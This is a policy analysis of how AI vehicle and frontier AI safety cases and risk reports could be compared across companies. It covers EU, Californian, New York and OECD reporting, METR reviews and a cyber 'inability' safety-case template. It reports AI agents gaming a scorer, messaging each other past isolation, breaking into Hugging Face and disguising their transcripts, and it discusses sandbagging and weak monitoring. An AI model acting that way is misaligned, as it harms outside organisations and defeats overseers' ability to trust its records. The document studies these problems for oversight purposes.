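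The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through the way a company manages its data, tests and software changes. Regulators would then not have to approve a vehicle again each time its AI model changes, which would help with cars that receive frequent updates. As with ISO 26262, the risk is that a company shows it has a good process without showing that the car is safe.

### Comparing Waymo's and Aurora's safety cases

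Two American developers have published outlines of their safety cases. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, released its framework in 2021. Its top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this: the vehicle drives well in normal conditions, it stays safe when something fails, the company keeps improving it, the vehicle can cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

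Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The company groups hazards by source: the design of the vehicle's hardware and software, the vehicle's behaviour on the road, and the running of the service.

A reviewer can match some subjects across the Aurora and Waymo frameworks. Aurora would cover a broken sensor under failures, and Waymo mainly under the vehicle's design. Giving a cyclist enough room would come under normal driving for Aurora and behaviour for Waymo. Other subjects are harder to match. If a passenger leaves a taxi door open, Waymo might treat it as a problem with the service or with the vehicle, while Aurora's trucks have no passengers.

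These matches show only where each company discusses a subject, not whose trucks or taxis are safer, because the public frameworks leave out most of the evidence and many of the thresholds behind the claims. An authority with both complete safety cases could judge their relative safety better, though it would still be comparing motorway freight with city taxis.

It would also have to check what each company means by a good driver. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. Another company might use crash statistics for all drivers, which is an easier standard to beat. The UN group's proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they decided what a competent and careful driver would do. If a regulator required that explanation under the same heading in every safety case, reviewers could at least see when two companies had used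 different standards, even without a template for the whole argument.

### The Cruise crash and the time taken to revise the rules

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

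Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reduce risk after a crash. The EU's rules from the year before define a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that aims to reduce risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The safety concept section of the EU form covers this manoeuvre, but has no line about checking whether someone is under the car before it moves again. A developer could have fully described its plan for pulling over and still missed the danger. The engineer Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, later cited the crash as evidence that reaching a "minimal risk condition" is not enough in complicated situations.

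The hazard was new to these forms but foreseeable. A general prompt about behaviour after a crash could have led a good engineer to consider what the car should do after hitting someone, and the engineer might well have then thought of the hazard. The case is therefore stronger evidence against forms that require only a description of the planned manoeuvre than against prompts in general.

About five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. The third edition of UL 4600 had come out in March 2023, too early to reflect the crash. NHTSA published its list of possible guidance chapters, which includes "Post-Crash Behavior", almost three years after the crash and is accepting comments on it until July 2027. At the UN, a British paper from September 2026 treats as an open question what a car must do after reaching a minimal risk condition, including after a collision.

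The register's summaries of the two documents don't mention Cruise, so the regulators may have had other crashes in mind. The documents still give a rough idea of the delay. The current UN regulation will take about a year to go from the working group's approval to its earliest possible start date. If an amendment on this subject were ready by January 2028 and took as long, it would apply from early 2029, more than five years after the crash. In the meantime, a manufacturer that did not regard the official list as complete could add the hazard to its own safety case the day it read about the crash in a newspaper.

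## Whether today's frontier AI reports can be compared

As of late 2026, developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, report on their models' risks under an EU code of practice and a Californian law. New York has a similar law that has not yet taken effect. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire. All four specify subjects to cover or facts to give, but leave each company to decide how to argue that its models are safe.

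| Document | Standing in December 2026 | Nearest kind of template |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Part of a voluntary code | Required headings |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Part of the same code | Data form |
| EU serious-incident report | Part of the same code | Data form, with a section for analysis |
| California transparency report | Mandatory | Short list of required contents |
| California incident report | Mandatory | Data form |
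| New York's reports | Mandatory from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| OECD questionnaire | Voluntary | Data form with open questions |

Two companies' reports usually cover the same subjects, but it is harder to tell which model is riskier, because each company decides how to measure risk and how much is acceptable.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have to show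 compliance in some other way.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these companies, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

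Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The Code sets out the report's contents in five parts.

| Part | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| The model and its behaviour | How the company developed the model, how people use it, and which principles it is meant to follow |
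| Reasons for going ahead | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that justification, and how the company made its decision |
| Risks and safeguards | How the company looked for risks, all relevant test results, and the limits of its safeguards |
| Outside reports | Reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason no evaluator took part |
| Changes to the wider risks | Discoveries that could affect other models too, such as a much more efficient way to train them |

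These headings are required, and the safety argument belongs under the second. The company has to justify its decision in detail and explain its safety margin, which should allow for the possibility that the tests missed some of what the model can do or that users will get around the safeguards. For each relevant test, the company also supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's input and output. A reviewer can use these to check whether a score means what the company thinks it means.

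The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it might argue that a model can't carry out a cyberattack unaided, but that this would need to be reconsidered if the model gained new tools. The company must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or after a serious incident, a major change in how people use the model, or the discovery that its tests were misleading. For its most capable models, it must usually send the AI Office an update at least every six months regardless.

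In such a list, the company writes its defeaters in advance, and the list is one of the easier parts of two reports to compare. If one company would reconsider its argument after giving a model internet access and another would not, the AI Office can ask the second company why. But a company could choose conditions so extreme that they will never arise, and a reviewer would have to notice that.

The code has no common acceptance criteria for risk. Each company sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The company can describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", with a grid of probability and impact, or with percentages and amounts in euros. The drafters decided against key performance indicators, which might have given companies some shared measures. They strengthened the reporting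 requirements instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Official forms and the signatories' taskforce

The Commission's page on the code links to a Model Documentation Form, but not to any form for the Model Report. The documentation form records basic facts about a model, such as its size and licence. Under the transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories keep this information up to date for businesses that build products on the model, and for the AI Office if it asks. Completed forms are easy to compare, but they contain little information about whether a model is safe.

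The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different part of the code, and includes a detailed checklist on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. The code already describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough. Under it, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development, which a reviewer could check from an organisation chart. The code has no similar presumption about how much risk is acceptable.

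Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is supposed to help them apply the code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 the taskforce discussed how to learn about risks from the way people use a model after release. It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which companies may use to justify going further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Two companies with identical thresholds and test results could still make different decisions if one of them invokes such a clause. CADE's account mentions no shared form or threshold.

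The Commission has come closest to a standard form for serious incidents, for which it published a reporting template in November 2025. Under the code, a company reports when the incident happened, who was harmed, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the company has done about it. After learning that its model was involved, the company has two days to file a first report if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A later report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguard that failed. If the company doesn't have some of the information yet, it notes that in the report.

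These reports should be fairly easy to compare once companies have filed them, but the bigger difficulty is which events companies have to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that similar ones in future may fall outside the rules. A regulator that counted reports could then conclude that a company had a good safety record when the company just didn't have to report its incidents.

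### California, New York and the OECD

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires developers to publish a transparency report, and large developers must include summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how outsiders were involved. They must explain whether and how they manage these risks, but the law sets no standard for managing them well. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they can put this information in a longer document such as a system card or model card, the descriptions developers already publish alongside their models. Two companies can therefore comply with documents that are organised quite differently.

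Large developers also use their own models internally, often before anyone else can. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The rule, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, calls for a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" chosen by the developer, but it doesn't set a format. The California Legislature left Cal OES to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries, and the office could add its own form. If one company reports every three months and another every six, an official who compares their latest summaries may be looking at models from different periods.

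California's incident report is much shorter than the EU's, so the same incident could produce a full analysis of causes for the EU but only a few lines for California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the California report must give the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Large developers normally have 15 days to file it, and the public can't obtain it under the state's public records law.

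New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this version as closer to California's law than earlier ones were, though still different in some respects. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so the office could issue an official form later. Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement identifying themselves, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains, and this statement is effectively a data form.

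Outsiders will see less than officials do. In New York, a company may remove trade secrets and security information from its transparency report if it justifies the removal and keeps records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 2028 the state's new office will publish an annual report on incidents, with information anonymized and combined across companies (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the provision). In the EU, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law, while the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office is therefore much better placed to compare companies than a journalist or a rival regulator.

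The OECD questionnaire was designed for public comparison. Organisations describe how they follow the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD publishes their answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that publication is not an endorsement. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to complete the questionnaire at least once a year and to attest that their answers are accurate.

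Some questions in the OECD's original version invite a yes or no, such as whether the organisation publishes clear reports on what its systems can and can't do. Others are open, such as how it deals with incidents and misuse. One company might answer an open question by describing its emergency procedures and another by listing its research projects. Both answers could be true and useful, but a reader couldn't rank them. The questions are also about organisations rather than particular models, so even perfect answers would not show whether one model is safer than another.

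*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) uses submissions from 20 organisations to describe how they approach risk management, transparency and other subjects, and calls its insights preliminary. A summary from the Mexican university UDLAP recommends more structured guidance, with examples for the open questions, to make reports more comparable. The OECD (2026) released version 2.0 in May to bring in more kinds of organisation, particularly small and medium-sized companies. That may make comparison harder, because a question that a small software company can answer has to be fairly general.

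### METR's example framework

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has written something closer to a template that a company could complete. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a sample of the policy in which a company explains how it will assess and control risks. In a Model Report, the company then applies that policy to a particular model. METR wrote the sample from the perspective of an imaginary developer, and a real company could adapt its wording for the risk tiers. The sample is available in English, French and Chinese.

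The first version drew mainly on the third draft of the EU code. METR (2025) updated it in August, after the final code appeared, and released it into the public domain, so anyone can copy it without permission or acknowledgement. In November METR (2025) marked which parts come from the EU code, which from SB 53, and which from neither, so an author can see what a company has to include and what METR added.

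METR's *Published company policies* describes the sample as illustrative and not a recommendation. The sample's first version also carried a warning that nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance. Still, an inexperienced company that needs a framework quickly has an obvious reason to start from it. If many companies kept the sample's risk tiers, their frameworks would be easier to compare than under the EU code alone. But those tiers would become a common standard without any regulator having decided that they were strict enough.

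It is unclear whether companies have copied the sample. Similar wording wouldn't prove it, because some of the sample's ideas may have started with the companies. METR's secondary sources for the sample included its own survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counted twelve company policies published by March 2025. A better test would be to check frameworks published since November 2025 for sentences that METR marked as coming from neither the EU code nor SB 53.

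### Biological risk measured in two ways

Developers often measure biological risk as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that these evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The two reports in this table are invented, but both would be allowed under the EU code as long as each company justified its choices.

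| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model greatly helps beginners with a known threat | The model helps experts create a new threat |
| Test | A trial with volunteers | Expert-written questions for the model, with volunteers for a few tasks |
| Baseline | Volunteers with only a search engine | Volunteers with last year's model |
| Risk estimate | "Moderate" | A range of percentages |
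| Conclusion | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The two companies' reports reach matching conclusions but have very little else in common. Company A's threshold is about beginners and Company B's is about experts, so a model could cross one without coming near the other. The estimates are also hard to compare, because nobody outside Company A knows what percentage "moderate" stands for.

The baseline can change the result even if everything else is the same. Imagine that 10 out of 100 volunteers complete a task with a search engine, 30 with last year's model, and 35 with the new one. If Company A uses the search engine as its baseline and Company B uses last year's model, Company A would report an uplift of 25 percentage points and Company B an uplift of 5. A reader who compared these figures would think Company B's model was much safer, although both companies' models had the same effect. If Company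 B measured each new model against the one before, it could also report small increases every year while the total grew large.

GovAI recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standard format and link each threshold to a named response. This would be a small data form inside the Model Report. A line for the baseline would show where companies' baselines differ, and the AI Office could remove that difference by specifying which baseline to use. Officials would still have to decide whether 25 points is too much.

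They would also have to consider safeguards, since a company can release a capable model with filters that block dangerous requests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a model with high uplift and strong filters is safer than a model with low uplift and weak filters.

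### Comparing Anthropic's reports with each other

Even reports from the same company can be difficult to compare. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company had changed its thresholds since February for two of the main risks: AI that automates AI research, and AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", though it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

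Someone comparing the two reports must work out whether the models became more dangerous, the threshold changed, or Anthropic judged similar evidence differently. Anthropic makes this easier by listing the changes near the start. A reader comparing Anthropic's report with another developer's would have no such list, because neither company has to explain how its thresholds differ from the other's.

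The 186-page August report covers three threats, but, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, Anthropic set out a formal argument only about misalignment. That argument is recognisably a safety case, with eight main claims, two of which have subclaims, and a section on how the argument could be wrong.

One of the main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", as do Anthropic's tests of the finished models. Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong make it "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models. No single claim supports "very unlikely", and the four together can do so only if they are reasonably independent, so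 that a kind of misalignment missed by one would probably show up in another.

Another company could use the words "very unlikely" based on a single set of tests. A form that recorded only the rating would make the two conclusions look the same. If both companies had to complete an argument template with these four smaller claims, a reader could see that one of them had supported only the last. However, a company with different evidence would have to alter the template.

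Using the same reviewer for every company is another way to make them comparable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month-long exercise in which METR examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The same people could ask each company about the same subject at about the same time, and follow up when an answer was vague. This avoids some of the differences in dates and definitions that affect separate reports. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR described the exercise as a pilot.

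### Scores and empty sections

Outsiders can also try to compare companies by grading their policies for managing risk. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes criteria for doing this. Experts could apply the criteria in a survey, or they could grade the policies, discuss their reasons at a workshop, and then revise their grades. An auditor with access to confidential information could also grade the policies. The criteria don't specify what a company should commit to, so a company may not learn from a low grade how to improve. A grade also can't show whether the company followed its policy for a particular model.

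In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined which sections people had filled in across 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. People completed the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. So providing a heading doesn't ensure that anyone writes under it, even for limitations and evaluation, which a safety reviewer would need most. But most of these models were far from the frontier, and no regulator was going to review the cards. A company that expects the AI Office to reject an incomplete report has a stronger reason to fill in every section.

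### What METR learned from withheld evidence

A completed template may still omit what a reviewer needs. In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the company's August argument using the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

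The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version already had a long appendix on monitoring, including evaluations and a section on important limitations, so a form with a heading for monitoring would have changed nothing.

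A regulator could require such cases. The EU code requires a company to give the AI Office, in addition to the random samples, any record of a model's behaviour that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But the company decides which records qualify, and an official has to read them closely enough to see what they imply about the monitoring.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than people can check it. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it called a factor above two plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading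 indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A form that recorded only whether the acceleration was above or below a factor of two would have hidden how close the decision was, while a central estimate and a range would have shown it. This case therefore supports a better data form as well as an expert reviewer.

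A company can also discover new facts while preparing for a reviewer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If Anthropic had filled in a form in July, it would have honestly reported three incidents.

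For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Regulators could require a similar table in every public summary, so that readers comparing two companies would know which conclusions depend on evidence that outsiders can't check.

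## Whether a frontier AI safety argument can be written as a template

Until recently, developers mostly justified releasing a frontier model with an inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an example that divides this claim into dangerous abilities the model must not have. In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a much more detailed version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Some of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models.

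The argument that Goemans and colleagues call a template is closer to a large argument pattern, because a developer would put it inside a safety case that also covers other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The argument is now two years old, which is long enough to see how well it has aged.

### From cyber risk down to test scores

The template starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, because Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could yet calculate such risks reliably. It then divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones that AI might make possible. Developers can test for conventional attacks, but for novel ones the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary.

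The developer then divides conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example that Goemans and colleagues work through in full, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a water company's systems. The attacker might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The danger is that the analyst could perform as well as someone in the next tier up, a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years' experience. Under the template, an improvement that leaves the analyst below the apprentice's level does not count as uplift.

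A developer can concentrate on the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This inference is less reliable for AI than for people, because AI models are sometimes good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy.

The developer can't test a model by letting it attack a real water company, so it uses proxy tasks. In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a string of characters in a system with a known flaw, and anyone who retrieves the string has solved the task. One set of tasks covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The developer also chooses the evaluation setups, which might have volunteers use the model through a chat window or have the model work as an agent. The agent setup matters because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that does better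 than the attacker would by asking the model questions.

Finally, the developer argues that the scores reflect everything the model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for example with better instructions, extra tools, or further training on solved tasks. The scores may be too low because the evaluators didn't try hard enough, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In words, the branch is roughly this:

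A template for a cyber safety argument could read: "We claim that releasing {model} poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot raise {attacker} to the level of {next tier} at {method} against {target}. We tested this with {proxy tasks}, on which a score of {threshold} represents the level of {next tier}. {Experiments with people, expert opinion} show that the tasks and threshold are adequate. {Volunteers using the model / the model as an agent / both} scored {result}, which is below the threshold. We also claim that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability and that the model did not deliberately underperform."

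### Completing the template with invented scores

Suppose a developer recruits volunteers and gives each of them 40 tasks in finding flaws and 40 in exploiting them. The table shows the average scores.

| Group | Flaws found | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with a search engine | 6 | 2 |
| Non-experts using the model | 14 | 7 |
| Apprentices with a search engine | 22 | 18 |

The model more than doubled the non-experts' score for finding flaws, but they still did much worse than the apprentices. The developer also ran the model as an agent, which found 12 flaws and exploited 6, again below the apprentices' level. If the tasks are a good guide to real attacks, and the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, then the model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level for this kind of attack. If the same is true of the other risk models, and the company can deal with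 novel attacks, the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk follows.

The template treats each of these claims as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions use probabilities. Suppose the developer is 90% sure of each of four claims: that the tasks are suitable, the threshold is right, the results are accurate, and the elicitation was thorough. If the claims are independent, the developer should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

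### Where a developer could avoid thinking

Whenever the template by Goemans and colleagues divides a claim into parts, it adds a claim that the parts cover everything. It leaves three of these added claims as assumptions with no evidence, so a developer could copy them without checking whether they are true.

Goemans and colleagues say that, as a matter of logic, every attack is either conventional or novel, since the two are opposites. But their glossary defines conventional attacks as those that use techniques people have already observed, and novel attacks as those that use unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has tried would be neither. Defining novel attacks as all those that aren't conventional would solve this.

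The second assumption is that proxy tasks are adequate if the developer has chosen suitable tasks and thresholds. But time may also matter, since the attacker has several weeks and the volunteers might have only an afternoon. The third assumption is that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might understate the model's ability. None of the defeaters that Goemans and colleagues discuss directly challenges either assumption.

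Developers also have a lot of freedom in choosing tasks. Suppose half of the tasks in finding flaws involve websites and half involve industrial control software. The same total scores could break down like this:

| Group | Websites (20 tasks) | Industrial control (20 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts using the model | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Apprentices with a search engine | 11 | 11 | 22 |

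With the model's help, non-experts are better than apprentices at finding flaws in websites. The total doesn't show this danger, which matters because an attacker can choose where to attack and might get into the water company through its customer website. The developer would need to break down the exploitation scores in the same way, because an attacker must also exploit the flaw after finding it.

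A developer that dropped the website tasks would report a score of 1 against 11, which looks even safer. Choosing tasks that are hard for everyone wouldn't work as well, because the apprentices' score would fall too. The developer would have to choose tasks that are unusually hard for its model, and after months of testing it probably knows which ones they are.

Two of the template's defeaters cover this problem. One is that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly, and the other is that combined scores may not represent the full range of the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks, or following a standard for them. But an outsider who sees only the final list can't tell which tasks the developer dropped. A stronger acceptance criterion would require outsiders to choose the tasks before anyone runs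 the model on them, and the developer to report a separate score for each kind of task.

The branch on novel attacks has a different weakness. Its evidence is monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for withdrawing the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that no argument connects this evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence would show that the company is ready to respond to a new kind of attack, but not that its model won't make one possible. Wassyng and colleagues had found the same gap between evidence and claim in industrial safety cases.

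Goemans and colleagues do list defeaters for this branch. Harm could spread faster than the company can react, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a model from sale. A company that has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't withdraw it at all. The template leaves the answers to whoever writes the full safety case.

### How the argument aged

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that the argument suits only models with low enough capabilities, and that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold.

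Results soon began to approach it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeed at 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The Institute's apprentice level may not match the template's exactly, but a model that can do half of these tasks alone can probably help a non-expert a great deal.

The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has also grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A model family three doublings short of a threshold would reach it in two years at the first rate and in about 14 months at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

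GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the Institute's expert-level tasks (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). It also completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, although the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By July, the Institute had found that two newer models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over such a network (Epoch AI, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The Institute estimated the same attacks would take human experts several working days.

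When GPT-5.5 was tested, no model had completed the Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. This result would not be enough for a developer to show that its model is below the template's threshold, even though the template's example is about infrastructure. The threshold is whether the model can raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, which is much easier than attacking an industrial plant without human help.

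The break-in at Hugging Face that month was a real attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how it began. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. OpenAI says one attack combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. After this, OpenAI could not credibly argue that these models were too weak to help a non-expert find and exploit flaws.

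Leading developers now need a different argument. According to Epoch AI, as of July OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting their generally available models and offering the strongest cyber abilities only through special access programmes. Goemans and colleagues would call this a control argument, in which the model could do harm but safeguards prevent it. A developer making that argument has to test whether users can get around the safeguards, and the cyber template doesn't cover such tests.

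The inability argument still works for weaker models. It is especially useful to developers that publish their models' weights, because users can remove safeguards from such models. But it may not stay useful for long. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to a leading model released five months earlier, whereas in 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. The Institute cautions that the shorter gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in leading models' capabilities.

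### What the break-in did to the evidence

The template asks the developer to keep transcripts of test runs and have an independent reviewer read them. METR found that agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing in at least one place, for example by making one command look like another. All of these changes were small, but reviewers can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate.

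An updated template should treat sandbagging as a real possibility. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called it hypothetical and thought it very unlikely that the models of the time were capable of it. But the agents at OpenAI spent days working out how the scorer would judge them, and a model would need a similar understanding to underperform convincingly. The incident isn't evidence of sandbagging, because the agents were trying to raise their scores, and inflated scores would make an inability argument harder to complete.

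The template's main protection against sandbagging is to train the model further on examples of solved tasks, which should bring out any ability the model has been hiding. Goemans and colleagues list two ways this could fail. The examples may be poor ones for that model, or the model may learn to solve them without applying the method to new tasks. A developer could therefore see no improvement after the training and wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

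The incident also cast doubt on the template's assumption that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important causes of low scores. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. Their scores might have been low even with good elicitation and no sandbagging. Impossible tasks also cause low scores, although the template partly covers them with a review of errors in the evaluation.

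### Templates that expire and templates that mislead

A template stops applying when a developer can no longer fill it in honestly and reach its conclusion. Suppose non-experts using a newer model find 30 flaws, compared with 22 for apprentices. The claim of no uplift is then false, and the developer needs a different argument. Templates should fail this way because both the developer and the regulator can see that the template no longer applies.

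A template misleads when a developer can complete it with accurate figures and still reach a false conclusion. This could happen with the website tasks, where the total score of 14 against 22 is accurate but hides a dangerous ability. The template already had this weakness in 2024, so its age is not the cause.

A template that should expire can also start to mislead if its threshold moves. In the main text, Goemans and colleagues say evaluators should measure what people can do unaided, for example with only internet search. In the glossary, however, both the non-expert and the apprentice have access to commercial AI models. If the developer follows the glossary, apprentices using last year's model might find 33 flaws while non-experts using the new model find only 30, so the new model would pass. Each new generation of models could raise both scores, so the argument might never expire, however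 dangerous the models became. The choice of baseline causes a similar problem in tests of biological risk. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a baseline of people working without AI.

A regulator could also say when to stop using the template. For example, it might require a different argument once the model closes more than half the gap between non-experts and apprentices. With the first set of invented scores, the model closes exactly half the gap in finding flaws, from 6 to 14 out of a possible 22. The developer could still use the template, but would know that it probably couldn't use it for its next model.

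### A library of reusable templates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* covers much more than cyber risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and built a library of claims, arguments, evidence and patterns. They found that developers often claim their systems are no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

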